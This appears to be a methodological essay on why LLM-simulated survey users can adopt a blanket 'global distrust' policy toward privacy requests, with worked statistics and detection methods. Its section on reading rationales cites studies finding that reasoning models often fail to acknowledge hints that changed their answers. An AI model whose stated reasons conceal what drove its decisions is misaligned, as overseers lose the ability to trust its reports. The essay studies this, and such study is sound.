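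Real results may be less tidy because causes can add up. Suppose that people's inclination to disclose follows a bell curve and that the link raises disclosure from 40% to 60%. If a cautious default lowered everyone's inclination by one standard deviation, the rates would be about 11% and 23%, still a visible effect of 12 points. If a privacy-minded biography lowered it by another standard deviation, the rates would be about 1% and 4%. The link would still shift the simulated users' inclinations by the same amount, but a small study could easily miss the 3-point difference in disclosure. The persona would then have outweighed the link without making the model insensitive to it, and removing either source of caution would make the effect visible again.

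Li and colleagues varied both the persona and the cue, but they had no arm without a persona and no hand-written attitudes, so their results cannot separate these causes. All five explanations remain untested for decisions about disclosing information. Simulated privacy surveys give some support to unconditional wording and cautious defaults. The evidence on exaggeration comes mostly from politics and demographic stereotypes, and the evidence on staying in character comes from research on personality. There is little evidence on missing rewards beyond the shoplifting test. Unconditional wording fits the sign-up result best because it can explain both the fairly realistic questionnaire answers and the false details on every page, but a single experiment that adds an exception to the wording could overturn that judgment.

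## What global distrust does to a study's conclusions

The harm a global distrust policy does depends on what the researcher wants to learn. In a fictional study, a company that makes a sleep-tracking app asks its users to share their sleep records with medical researchers. The current consent notice is a page of legal text, and a designer has written a shorter one that explains who will receive the records and how to withdraw. Among real users, 40% would share their records after reading the current notice and 55% after the new one. The designer doesn't know these rates and shows each notice to 1,000 simulated users, whose persona prompts describe them as careful about privacy. In each group, 40 (4%) agree to share.

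### A false null result

The designer concludes that the new notice makes no difference, although it would raise sharing by 15 percentage points. The 95% interval for the simulated effect runs from about −1.7 to +1.7 points, while an experiment with 200 people per notice would give an interval about 20 points wide. The simulation's narrower interval shows only how much the estimate would vary if the designer drew more users from the same model with the same prompts, so it doesn't make the simulation better evidence than the experiment. Simulating 10,000 users per notice would narrow the interval to about half a point on either side of the estimate, but the estimate would still be wrong.

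A merely cautious simulation can still get the effect right, because only a change in its error between the two notices matters. Let e₀ be the simulated rate minus the human rate under the current notice, and e₁ the same difference under the new one. Then

simulated effect − human effect = e₁ − e₀

Here e₀ is 4 − 40 = −36 points and e₁ is 4 − 55 = −51 points, so the simulated effect is 15 points too low.

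Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, also argue more generally that even small errors can bias an estimate if they vary with the factor under study. They cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

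Simulations usually err in the other direction. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Cui and colleagues used language models to simulate 156 published experiments. The simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. The effects also tended to be too large. A researcher who knows this might shrink every simulated effect as a precaution, but shrinking an effect of zero leaves it at zero. The researcher might even find a simulated null result especially convincing, because models rarely produce one.

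### Too few people at risk

Anyone who uses the understated disclosure rate to estimate harm will underestimate it. If a million people will see the notice, the simulation implies that 40,000 of them will share their records. In fact, 400,000 would share them with the current notice and 550,000 with the new one. A breach of the database would affect 10 to 14 times as many people as the company expected. The simulation also doesn't show that switching to the new notice would add 150,000 people's records to the database.

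This error is dangerous because it can make a harmful notice look safe. Suppose the new notice worked by hiding that the researchers could sell the records. Simulated users who refuse everything would refuse this too, and a reviewer might conclude the wording was harmless. Li and colleagues urge caution about using simulated users for this kind of safety testing, because theirs often applied security rules too widely or behaved in idealised ways.

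The wrong rate can also make the follow-up human study too small. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point rise in sharing. It would need about 380 people per notice if the starting rate were the simulated 4%, but about 1,530 at the real rate of 40%, because yes-or-no answers vary more when the split is closer to even. If the company relied on the simulation, it would recruit about a quarter of the participants it needed.

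### A ranking made of noise

Designers often want to know which of several versions works best, and may not care about the exact size of the effect. Suppose a company has five notices that would lead 40%, 45%, 48%, 52% and 55% of people to share. It shows each one to 100 simulated users who agree 4% of the time whatever they read. By chance alone, the highest and lowest counts will typically differ by four or five users. A result such as 7 against 2 makes one notice look more than three times as persuasive as another, but a rerun would probably produce a different winner. Picking the notice with the highest count gives an average human sharing rate of 48%, the same as picking one at random.

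Larger samples would remove the noise but would not make the ranking useful. If a word in one notice made the model agree slightly more often, a large enough simulation would produce a statistically significant winner that reflected only a quirk of the model. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) describes a real discrepancy of this kind, in which GPT-4o did not reproduce people's biases and introduced some of its own, so the simulation and the human experiment led to different findings.

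Some researchers recommend using simulations only for rankings, because models tend to exaggerate effects. Hullman and colleagues warn that even these rankings are less precise than they look. In four simulated experiments by Manning and colleagues, the model got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. Differences between two drafts of a notice are often small too. A ranking can still be correct if a simulation exaggerates every effect by the same factor, but not if the simulated users ignore the notices.

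### Concern that seems to decide everything

Global distrust can also exaggerate the link between what people say about privacy and what they do. Suppose half of the app's users say they worry about privacy. With the current notice, 36% of the worried users and 44% of the others would share their records, so the correlation between worry and refusal is only 0.08. In the simulation, none of the worried users share and 8% of the others do. The gap is still 8 points, but the correlation rises to 0.20 because all of the sharing comes from users who aren't worried.

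The simulated data would not show the privacy paradox, so the company might conclude that worried users will never take part and stop asking them. Among real people, though, worried users would make up 45% of those who share.

Li and Ji measured a similar exaggeration in their climate simulations. Among people, belief in climate change had a correlation of 0.11 with action, measured by a task that let participants earn up to eight planted trees. In GPT-4o-mini's simulation, the correlation was 0.39 with the standard prompt and 0.75 with a prompt that first inferred the person's values and beliefs. Li and Ji ran the questions about belief and action separately, so the model was not staying consistent with its earlier answers.

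An exaggerated correlation does not prove that the estimated treatment effects are wrong, however, so a researcher has to check the two separately. The prompt that raised the correlation to 0.75 also produced the most accurate treatment effects, with an average error of 5.4 to 5.8 points across the three models, compared with 8.7 to 9.4 for the standard prompt.

Other simulated surveys have similar problems. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work in which simulated philosophers' answers to different questions were too strongly correlated. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) fitted regressions to simulated respondents' attitudes and test performance, but for most of the models, these regressions failed to predict real people's performance. The mediation in the simulated data, where one variable acts through another, was also partly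 invented. A privacy researcher who used such data to test whether concern reduces sharing by raising perceived risk could therefore find a pathway that does not exist in people.

### What individual accuracy can show

One way to look for such errors is to compare each simulated user with the person it represents, as Flemings and Annavaram did in PrivacySIM. Its five source studies covered health chatbots, AI agents' access to personal data, the reuse of ChatGPT histories, the sharing of personal information with chatbots, and bots in group chats. Each person had answered 7 or 10 of the selected questions, giving 9,400 answers in total. On the one 0-to-100 scale, a simulated answer counted as correct if it was within 15 points of the person's own.

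The best accuracy, 40.4%, came from Gemini 3.1 Pro with a prompt that described the person's past experience with AI and their stated privacy attitudes. Prompts with only attitudes were often less accurate than prompts with only experience, though sometimes only slightly. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, matched 38.6% of answers with attitudes and 39.3% with experience. For Gemma 4 31B, attitudes worked slightly better.

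The results for different groups of people count against leaving privacy concern out of personas, even though concern predicts behaviour poorly and might trigger global distrust. The table averages four models and compares prompts with no persona to prompts that describe both experience and attitudes.

| Stated concern | AI experience | No persona | With persona | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
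| High | High | 33.90% | 37.25% | 3.35 |
| High | Moderate | 33.88% | 42.41% | 8.53 |
| Moderate | Moderate | 39.94% | 41.53% | 1.59 |
| Low | High | 35.44% | 36.51% | 1.07 |
| Low | Low | 36.00% | 39.26% | 3.26 |

Personas helped most for the 226 highly concerned people with moderate AI experience. These people are less willing to share than the average user the models assume by default, and describing their concern could correct that assumption. The personas also described their AI experience, which may explain some of the improvement, but removing the description of concern might make the simulation worse for the people it describes best.

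When personas included experience and attitudes, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 36.3% to 40.4%, but the share of answers that missed by more than half the scale also rose, from 14.1% to 16.1%. This is consistent with the idea that a persona can push some answers too far, though the figures do not show whether the large misses were too cautious or too trusting.

None of these scores can show whether a simulated user followed a fixed policy, because accuracy does not measure how answers change with the situation. In the consent-notice study, simulated users who always refused would match 60% of people under the current notice and 45% under the new one, an average of 52.5%. A simulation that had the right sharing rates, 40% and 55%, but picked at random who shares would match 52% and 50.5%, an average of about 51%. The simulation that always refuses would score higher, although the other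 one gets the effect of the notice exactly right.

Detecting a fixed policy requires pairs of questions that differ in one cue, such as the sign-up page with and without its link. Some PrivacySIM questions come close to this. The health study includes questions about how acceptable it is for a government agency to see someone's mental-health information, first if the person has consented and then if the agency will store the information. But the accuracy scores average over such questions, so checking whether each simulated person's answers varied enough would require a reanalysis. The model also receives these conditions together in one questionnaire, which makes them easy to compare, whereas the app's users would see only one consent notice.

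### A model that still granted essential requests

A privacy description does not always make a model refuse everything. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 smartphone users to write a short statement of their privacy preferences. The participants then made 14,682 decisions to allow or deny apps' requests for access to things like their location, contacts and camera. GPT-4o decided on the same requests with and without each person's statement.

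Some requests were essential because the user had started a task that needed the access, as taking a picture needs the camera. Others were discretionary, with no clearly right answer. The last two columns of the table give GPT-4o's refusals of requests that the user had allowed, as a share of all decisions on that type of request.

| Type of request | Denied by people | Wrongly refused without the statement | Wrongly refused with the statement |
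|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary | 54% | 5.94% | 15.86% |
| Essential | 8% | 0% | 0.98% |

The statements made the model more cautious. People allowed about 46% of discretionary requests, and GPT-4o's refusal rate for the requests they allowed rose from roughly one in eight to one in three. The published figures imply that, with the statements, it refused about 52% of all discretionary requests but under 2% of essential ones. A global distrust policy would have produced high refusal rates for both.

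This is only a partial counterexample, because GPT-4o was deciding for a user rather than playing a study participant. Its instructions were to weigh functionality against security, which may have kept it from refusing essential requests. The statements also came from real people and could include conditions, such as sharing location only for navigation, that a short invented biography might leave out. Finally, a model could respond to the large difference between essential and discretionary requests and still ignore the wording of a consent notice.

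What counts as a mistake depends on whether the model is assisting a person or predicting their decisions. Groschupp and colleagues showed participants 326 cases in which the model had refused something the participant had allowed, along with the model's reasons. In 59.82% of these cases, the participant now agreed with the model. An assistant that refuses such requests may be giving good advice, although the reasons may have been persuasive without being right. Each refusal was still a wrong prediction of what the person would do unprompted.

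GPT-4o remained cautious even when it had evidence about the person. When Groschupp and colleagues gave it up to eight of a user's own decisions as examples, its refusals of requests the user had allowed rose by another 7 to 8 percentage points, and overall agreement fell slightly.

### Which uses suffer most

Li and colleagues consider current simulations potentially useful for suggesting hypotheses, risky for safety testing, and too inaccurate for estimating adoption rates or effect sizes. The consent-notice study leads to a similar ranking of these uses when simulated users have a global distrust policy.

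| Use | Result in the consent-notice study | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating exposure to harm | 40,000 people per million instead of 400,000 to 550,000 | Very high |
| Estimating an effect | 0 points instead of 15 | Very high |
| Comparing designs | A winner picked by chance | Very high |
| Screening designs before a human study | The new notice never reaches people | High |
| Piloting a questionnaire | Only 4% of simulated users reach the questions for people who share | Moderate |
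| Listing possible objections | Many reasons to refuse, few to agree | Low |

Li and Ji suggest using simulated effects to choose which designs to test on people, at least until researchers have shown that the effects are accurate. This works well against false positives, since the human study will expose a design that only seemed to work, but it won't reveal a false null, because the company drops that design and has no reason to test it again. One safeguard would be to include a few of the rejected designs in the human study.

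Piloting a questionnaire on simulated users is less risky because people will still answer the final version. *UnexpectedParrots* uses simulated participants this way, to gather evidence about a study's materials before people see them. Distrustful simulated users can still reveal a confusing question or a missing answer option. But if nearly all of them refuse to share their records, the pilot will barely test the follow-up questions for people who agree.

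Researchers can also combine a large simulation with a smaller human sample, a method that Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration. In one simple version, the researcher simulates the human participants as well as a larger group, and calculates

corrected rate = S − (s − h)

where S is the sharing rate in the larger simulated group, s is the rate among the simulated versions of the human participants, and h is the rate among the participants themselves. If the human sample matched the population, the corrected rate for the current notice would be 4 − (4 − 40) = 40%, and for the new one 4 − (4 − 55) = 55%. Global distrust would no longer distort the result, but the simulation would add almost nothing to it, because users who nearly always refuse carry almost no information about who will share. Even simulations without this problem may add little. Hullman and colleagues describe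 a study of moral dilemmas in which 100,000 simulated decisions made a sample of 10,000 human ones as informative as about 11,300.

Global distrust does the least harm when simulated users are asked to list possible objections, because the list does not depend on how often people would refuse. A simulated user who distrusts every notice can still point out that a new one omits how long the researchers will keep the records. The designer can check this by reading the notice, and a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes. The list will still be one-sided, because simulated users who always refuse are unlikely to reveal why people agree, including bad reasons such as mistakenly thinking that the records are anonymous.

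## How to detect global distrust in a simulated-user study

The designer of the sleep-tracking notices could have found the fault by running the model a few thousand more times, varying both the persona and the situation. Comparing two notices under one kind of persona cannot show whether simulated users distrust everything or overlooked the change. Suppose that, on the sign-up page from earlier, a link to the privacy policy raises the share of people who give real details from 40% to 60%, and a researcher wants to know whether simulated users respond the same way.

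### Which personas and pages to run

The researcher starts with a cue that has already changed people's behaviour in an experiment. Before running the model, she writes down the human effect, its standard error and the smallest effect that would change a design decision, here 5 points. If she set these values after seeing the model's answers, she could choose them to get the result she wanted.

One drawback of using a published experiment is that the model may have read about it. Shao and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised one of the experiments they were simulating in all 20 attempts, although it did not reproduce the experiment's key figure. A model that remembers a famous result could respond to the cue in the published setting and ignore it on a new page. Researchers can reduce this risk by changing the scenario's incidental details. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*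 (2026) calls for a stricter check, in which researchers register the simulated predictions before a human trial starts and use models with documented training data.

The researcher then tests every persona condition on every page. Three conditions are enough to begin with: no persona, the four demographic facts, and a privacy-minded biography. The table gives the share of simulated users who disclose truthfully, based on 800 answers per cell.

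| Page | No persona | Four facts | Privacy-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sign-up page | 45% | 42% | 4% |
| With the policy link | 62% | 58% | 5% |
| With a link to a language menu | 46% | 41% | 4% |
| With a strong reason to sign up | 80% | 76% | 7% |
| With the reason and the policy link | 90% | 87% | 8% |
| Risk-free request | 98% | 97% | 52% |

The language-menu link is an irrelevant change. It takes up as much space as the policy link but should not affect whether anyone gives a real name. If it moved disclosure by 10 points, a 12-point effect from the policy link would be poor evidence that the model had responded to the privacy policy. Harry and Feng's simulation lost all its published effects after they added one neutral sentence, so several irrelevant changes are worth trying.

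The strong reason to disclose might be a document that a colleague has shared through the site. Running the page with this reason shows whether disclosure can rise at all, and adding the policy link shows whether that cue works once disclosure has risen.

In the risk-free request, the site asks only which language to use. Almost everyone would answer truthfully, but a few people might not, since the smartphone users studied by Groschupp and colleagues denied 8% of requests even when an app needed the access for a task they had started. A truthful-answer rate of 52% is far below what these figures would lead us to expect, which suggests that the privacy-minded users apply their caution to nearly any question.

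Each answer has to come from a fresh session so that the model has no record of the other pages. Shao and colleagues collected more than 50,000 such answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 alone, so collecting the 14,400 in the table is feasible. The researcher should also run the pages in random order and use one fixed version of the model, because a provider's update halfway through could look like an effect of the cue.

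Before calling the policy global, the researcher has to repeat the comparison using other kinds of cues, such as page design or control over publication.

### Measuring the response

In the table, the policy link raises disclosure by 17 points without a persona, 16 points with the four facts and 1 point with the privacy-minded biographies. With n independent answers per page, the 95% interval for a cue effect is

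(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n]

where p₀ and p₁ are the disclosure rates without and with the link. For 100 answers per page and rates near 50%, which is the number Li and colleagues collected for their sign-up page, the margin is about 14 points either way. An observed effect of 10 points could then reflect a true effect anywhere from −4 to 24. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 770 answers per page. With the 800 in the table, the three effects are 17 ± 5, 16 ± 5 and 1 ± 2 points.

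The formula assumes that the answers are independent. If 100 personas are run ten times each and answers from the same persona have a correlation of 0.8, the 1,000 answers estimate the disclosure rate about as precisely as 122 answers from different personas. Adding new personas is therefore usually better than rerunning old ones.

Showing both pages to the same personas also narrows the margin of error. Suppose that 40 of 100 personas always disclose, 40 never do, and 20 disclose only when they see the link. Comparing each persona with itself gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, whereas two separate groups of 100 would give about 14.

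The persona-by-cue interaction measures how much the biography changes the response to the link. It is the difference between the two cue effects, here 16 − 1 = 15 points, with an interval of about 10 to 20. Finding a significant link effect with one persona but not with the other would not establish an interaction, because the two effects can be almost the same size. The interaction combines the noise of four disclosure rates, so estimating it takes more data. Near 50% disclosure, a margin of error of 5 points takes about 6,150 answers in total, compared with 1,540 for a single cue effect.

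A difference in percentage points is safer to use than a ratio when few simulated users disclose. With 100 answers per page, one more or one fewer disclosure changes the difference by one point but can change a ratio greatly, as it does with the SP-ABCBench score. However, when nobody discloses on either page, the usual confidence interval for a difference has a margin of zero. Wilson's method, which most statistical software includes, gives a more sensible margin of ±3.7 points in that case with 100 answers per page.

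### Looking at individual personas

To find individual responses that cancel out in the average, the researcher runs each persona at least twice on each page and counts disagreements. Let B be the chance that a persona's answers to different pages disagree, and W the chance that two of its answers to the same page disagree, averaged over both pages. If persona i discloses with probability p₀ᵢ on the plain page and p₁ᵢ on the page with the link, then

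B − W = average of (p₁ᵢ − p₀ᵢ)²

The gap between B and W is the average squared change in a persona's chance of disclosing, so increases and decreases don't cancel. Suppose the link raises half of the personas from a 20% to an 80% chance of disclosing and lowers the other half from 80% to 20%. The cue effect is zero, but B is 0.68 and W is 0.32, and the gap of 0.36 reflects strong responses in both directions. Under a fixed policy, B and W are equal apart from sampling noise.

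The share of personas that never change their answer is easier to explain but also easier to misread, because it depends on the number of runs. A persona that discloses 10% of the time, whichever page it sees, has a 35% chance of giving the same answer in all ten runs, while one that discloses half the time will almost never do so. The researcher therefore has to report the number of runs along with the share.

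The human cue effect limits how large this share can realistically be. If each person's decision on each page is fixed, an effect of 20 points means the share should not exceed 80%.

Real respondents can also show how much one person's answers should vary across situations. The five studies that Flemings and Annavaram combined are suitable for this because each participant answered several questions. The researcher calculates the standard deviation of each participant's answers and of the simulated version's answers. For example, a participant's answers of 0, 3, 1 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 4 have a standard deviation of 1.6, while a simulated version's answers of 0, 0, 1 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.4. If most simulated users' answers vary this much less than their real counterparts' answers, the situation has too little influence on the simulated users.

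Some of the variation in people's answers is only inconsistency. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Park and colleagues in which people did not perfectly reproduce their own answers two weeks later, so the study judged simulated people relative to how well the real ones did. A fair comparison of variation would likewise subtract how much people's answers change when they are asked the same question again.

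### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

Suppose a smaller study finds disclosure rates of 50% without the link and 56% with it, from 100 simulated users per page. The difference is not statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +20 points, so the result is compatible with both no response and a response as strong as the human one. If the link raised disclosure from 40% to 55% among simulated users, a study of this size would fail to find a significant difference about four times in ten.

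An equivalence test requires evidence that the response is negligible. The researcher checks whether the 90% interval for the cue effect lies entirely within the limit she set in advance, 5 points either way. (Using a 90% interval amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.) The interval for the privacy-minded users in the table runs from −0.7 to +2.7 points, so they pass, and the researcher can say the link has no effect on them large enough to matter. When disclosure is near 50%, a simulation that truly ignores the link needs about 1,700 answers per page to have an 80% chance of passing.

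The researcher must also show that people respond more strongly than the simulated users. If the human effect is 20 points with a standard error of 5, the gap between the two effects is 19 points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 29. Together, the two results show that the simulated users ignore a cue that people respond to.

A second kind of equivalence test asks whether a simulation that does respond matches people closely enough. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the variance of the difference between the two effects:

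σ² = V₀ˢ/Nₛ + V₁ˢ/Nₛ + V₀ʰ/Nₕ + V₁ʰ/Nₕ

V is the variance of the answers on each page, N is the number of answers per page, s stands for simulated users, and h stands for humans. More model runs shrink only the first two terms. With the four facts, the simulated effect is 16 points, which is 4 points below the human effect. After allowing for noise, the researcher can claim agreement to within about 13 points. Unlimited model runs would narrow this margin only to about 12 points, because the uncertainty in the human experiment would remain.

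The precision floor, a term from Shao and colleagues, is the smallest limit that any independent simulation can meet. It is 1.645 times the human standard error, or about 8 points in this example. For yes-or-no answers near 50%, the human study needs about 540 people per page to show that a simulation agrees to within 5 points, and about 136 to show agreement to within 10. The Viernheim experiment on promises of confidentiality had just over 60 people per letter, so its precision floor is about 13 points. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* had the same problem with two vaccination trials, whose human results were too imprecise to distinguish a simulation that recovered the treatment effect from one that understated it.

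Running the model more times can make a biased simulation more misleading. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) give the example of a question to which 40% of people but 60% of simulated people would say yes. With only a few simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide enough to include 40%. By about 18 answers, it has narrowed around the wrong value, 60%. They propose testing the simulation on similar questions with known human results and using the largest sample size at which the intervals still usually contain those results. For yes-or-no questions, that sample size also estimates how many real respondents the model is worth.

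### A cue that must produce a response

Even agreement with a precise human result can be uninformative if people barely responded. Shao and colleagues simulated an experiment in which Americans read that 79% of their compatriots think people in the country should try to fight global warming. The message hardly changed people's intention to speak out about climate change (0.007 standard deviations). Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an equivalence test with a simulated effect of 0.028, but so did two open-weight models that got the direction wrong, and a simulation that always predicted no effect would have passed too.

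The message shifted real people's beliefs about what others thought by 0.351 standard deviations, but shifted those of Claude's simulated respondents by only 0.065, about a fifth as much. The simulated respondents who had most underestimated public support adjusted their beliefs the most, as they should have. The simulated respondents reacted too weakly on average, but they weren't following a fixed policy. The outcome on which real people hardly changed could not have revealed this.

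A privacy study can use the same safeguard by measuring an outcome that has to change if the model detects the cue. After showing the page, the researcher could ask in a separate session how the site says it will handle personal data. If the answers improve with the link but disclosure does not change, the model has detected the link but the simulated user has not acted on it.

The method can also detect real responses. Shao and colleagues found that GPT-4 passed the equivalence test in 16 of the 84 survey-experiment comparisons where a permanent zero failed it, whereas a simulation with equal noise but no response would have passed in fewer than two.

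### When changing the cue changes something else

A serious objection to all these comparisons is that the two pages may differ in more than the link. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) simulated shoppers deciding whether to buy 40 grocery products at different prices. When they asked GPT-4o mini to fill in details the prompt had left out, it gave higher prices for the shopper's previous purchase and for competing products if the current price was higher. People in a matching survey bought less as prices rose, but simulated demand first rose and then fell.

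In a human experiment, random assignment keeps participants' backgrounds the same on average across groups. In a simulation, the model invents the shopper's background and can invent a different one for each price. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) finds that an intervention can change the simulated users' traits, so each version of an experiment effectively has different participants. It recommends treating simulated experiments as observational studies by default.

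On the sign-up page, the policy link might lead the model to treat the company as larger and as collecting more data. If the link by itself raised disclosure by 20 points and this inference lowered it by 20, the two effects would cancel, and the simulated users would look insensitive to the link.

However, some inferences are part of the effect being studied. The German voters who were promised confidentiality probably began to expect sensitive questions, and the voters in a good simulation should too. The link may change what a simulated user believes about the site, as long as it changes people's beliefs in the same way, but it should not change the user's age or whether they have ever been a victim of identity theft.

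Fill-in-the-blank questions can test for both kinds of change. In separate sessions, the researcher asks the model to complete sentences such as "This site shares my data with __ companies" and "In the past five years, I have had __ accounts hacked". The second sentence is a negative control, because the link cannot affect how many accounts were hacked in the past. If the model's answer to it changes when the link appears, the comparison is confounded. This is most likely in the arm without a persona, because nothing in its prompt fixes who the user is.

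To limit the drift, the researcher can write fuller scenarios that state the same company, purpose and personal history on every page. *The Illusion of Intervention* reports that specifying the relevant traits in the persona substantially reduced the drift. But the model can also give an added fact too much weight. When Gui and Toubia stated a competitor's price, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and otherwise refused, a rule that real shoppers rarely follow so strictly. When they expanded the personas from 14 traits to 30 in another test, the errors shrank at first and then grew. It is therefore safer to add only the facts that the probes show are changing.

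Gui and Toubia prefer to remove the ambiguity by telling the model that the experimenter chose the price at random. This reduced the error for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. The method is less suitable as the main test for global distrust, because telling the model that the link is the experimental treatment draws attention to the link and changes the task from answering as a person to predicting one. It is still useful as an extra arm. If the model predicts that the link will matter but the simulated users ignore it, the model has some information about how people respond, and the role-play is suppressing it.

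### Reading the rationales

Researchers can search the rationales for phrases such as "I never give my real name online". Ideally, they choose the phrases from half of the rationales and count them in the other half. They should then compare how often each phrase appears among users who withheld and users who disclosed. A phrase that is equally common in both groups is unrelated to the decision, even if it looks like direct evidence of a global policy.

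The next check is whether simulated users mention the link in their rationales, and whether those who do are more likely to change their answers. Suppose 200 users see both pages and 120 of them mention the link. If 30 of those 120 change their answers (25%) but only 4 of the other 80 do (5%), mentioning the link predicts a changed answer. If 20% of each group change their answers, the rationales merely describe the page.

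In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) asked 94 Indian women to rate three sunscreen concepts and explain their ratings. A statistical model predicted the ratings much better when it included the women's reasons. On 30 difficult cases, however, reasons generated by a language model made the predictions worse than using no reasons. The language model tended to repeat the product's selling points, even for women who had rejected them. A simulated user might likewise mention a privacy policy only because it is on the page.

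If simulated users don't mention the policy link, that is also only weak evidence that it didn't affect their decisions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without hints, then checked whether the models acknowledged the hints that had changed their answers. They did so 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. If a policy link changed the decisions of 20 simulated users, at similar rates about 8 to 18 of them would mention it. Young also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

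The number of acknowledgments a researcher finds depends heavily on which text they search. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a researcher who saves only the short explanation next to each decision could miss most of them. The count also depends on the classification method, since three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

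A model's rationale can stay much the same when its decision changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared pairs of answers to the same question and found that the reasoning behind opposite answers was 96% as similar as the reasoning behind matching ones. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer. A simulated user could therefore make a general statement about guarding its privacy and then give either a real name or a false one.

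All of this evidence comes from factual questions or product ratings, so the rates for privacy decisions may differ. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which reviews earlier work, concludes that reasoning models are more faithful than other models but far from perfect. It also tests faithfulness more directly by inserting an error into the reasoning and checking whether the model's continuation follows it. For a simulated user, the researcher could replace "I never give my real name online" with "I don't mind giving my name here" and let the model continue. If the model still gives a false name, the original sentence probably had little influence. A changed decision is harder to interpret, because the new sentence may have steered a model that had not relied on the old one.

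Rationales are most useful for suggesting what to vary next. If many mention fear of spam, the researcher can add a page that promises no marketing emails and see whether disclosure changes.

### From results to a diagnosis

In the example, the privacy-minded users almost certainly follow a global distrust policy if other cues give the same result. Disclosure is low, the effect of the link is equivalent to zero, and even a strong reason to sign up raises disclosure by only 3 points. The persona causes this, because the same model responds to the link in the other two columns.

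When disclosure is this low, the main alternative explanation is a floor effect. A response as strong as the human one would raise the disclosure rate from 4% to about 11%. The simulated users stayed at 5%, and 800 answers per page are enough to rule out a rise that large. If the starting rate were 1%, an equally strong response would raise it to only about 3.4%, and the researcher would need roughly 570 answers per page for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

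The top of a scale can hide effects in the same way. Shao and colleagues simulated a group discussion in which a facilitator had helped human groups share 2.9 more facts out of 30. The simulated groups already shared 27.24 facts without help, so a facilitator could add at most 2.76. If nearly all simulated users disclose, researchers need to test a more demanding request before they can conclude that the users are insensitive.

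Human rule-following, where simulated users refuse every request because some real people do, is the hardest diagnosis to confirm. Confirming it requires data from real people who fit the simulated users' description and have answered several requests. If 10% of those people refuse every request, about 10% of the simulated users should too. Existing datasets are enough to check this for some AI and chatbot scenarios, but not for most new products.

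A small study can sometimes provide enough new human data. If a new consent notice would raise the sharing rate from 40% to 55%, a study with about 170 people per notice has an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Measuring the size of the effect to within 5 percentage points requires about 750 people per notice.

| What the results show | Diagnosis | Next step | New human data |
|---|---|---|---|
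| Disclosure is low, the effects of several cues are equivalent to zero, and a strong reason barely raises disclosure | Global distrust policy, if people respond to those cues | Change the persona if the arm without one responds; otherwise change the model or scenario | Not needed for the diagnosis if precise results exist for these cues and people |
| The cue has a clear effect in the opposite direction from the human one | Reversed cue effect | Probe what the model infers from the cue | Needed if the human direction is uncertain |
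| Disclosure is near zero on both pages, but rises with a strong reason, and the cue then has an effect | Floor effect | Test the cue in the scenario with the reason | Needed to check the size of the effect in that scenario |
| The simulated users always refuse, and real people with the same description do so equally often | Human rule-following | Keep the persona | Needed unless the same people have already answered several requests |
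| The interval for the simulated effect includes both zero and the human effect | Undecided | Add simulated users | Not needed yet |
| The human effect is unknown, or too imprecise to distinguish from zero | Undecided | Stop adding model runs | Needed |

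## Persona designs and prompts meant to restore sensitivity to context

If a model responds to a cue only when it has no persona, a researcher can change the persona or the instructions that come with it. Researchers have tried adding advice about trade-offs, writing the biography with the scenario in mind, selecting the beliefs that matter in each scene, and building the persona from a person's earlier decisions. Li and colleagues tested the first two methods on tasks that vary a cue. Studies of the last two measured how well a model predicted people's opinions or survey answers, so they provide less evidence about global distrust.

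### Telling the model to weigh trade-offs

Theory-informed prompting adds three paragraphs of advice to the scenario, which Li and colleagues drew from the privacy calculus and bounded rationality. The model should answer as a typical person who makes quick judgments about benefit, trust, effort and risk. This person usually goes along with requests that feel clear and familiar, but may well refuse ones that feel vague or "slightly off". The prompt also includes a warning against assuming that "caution always means refusal", which is close to a direct ban on a global distrust policy.

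Across four models, the advice raised the average behaviour score by 3.05 points and lowered the average attitude score by 1.85. The effect depended on the persona.

| Persona | Behaviour score, standard prompt | Behaviour score, with advice | Attitude score, standard prompt | Attitude score, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 56.45 | 59.07 | 57.78 | 53.00 |
| Biographical | 56.26 | 61.47 | 65.77 | 58.96 |
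| Privacy-primed | 56.45 | 60.89 | 69.70 | 67.59 |
| Scenario-primed | 61.75 | 61.67 | 50.25 | 56.56 |

With the advice, biographical and privacy-primed personas scored about as well on behaviour as scenario-primed ones, which hardly changed.

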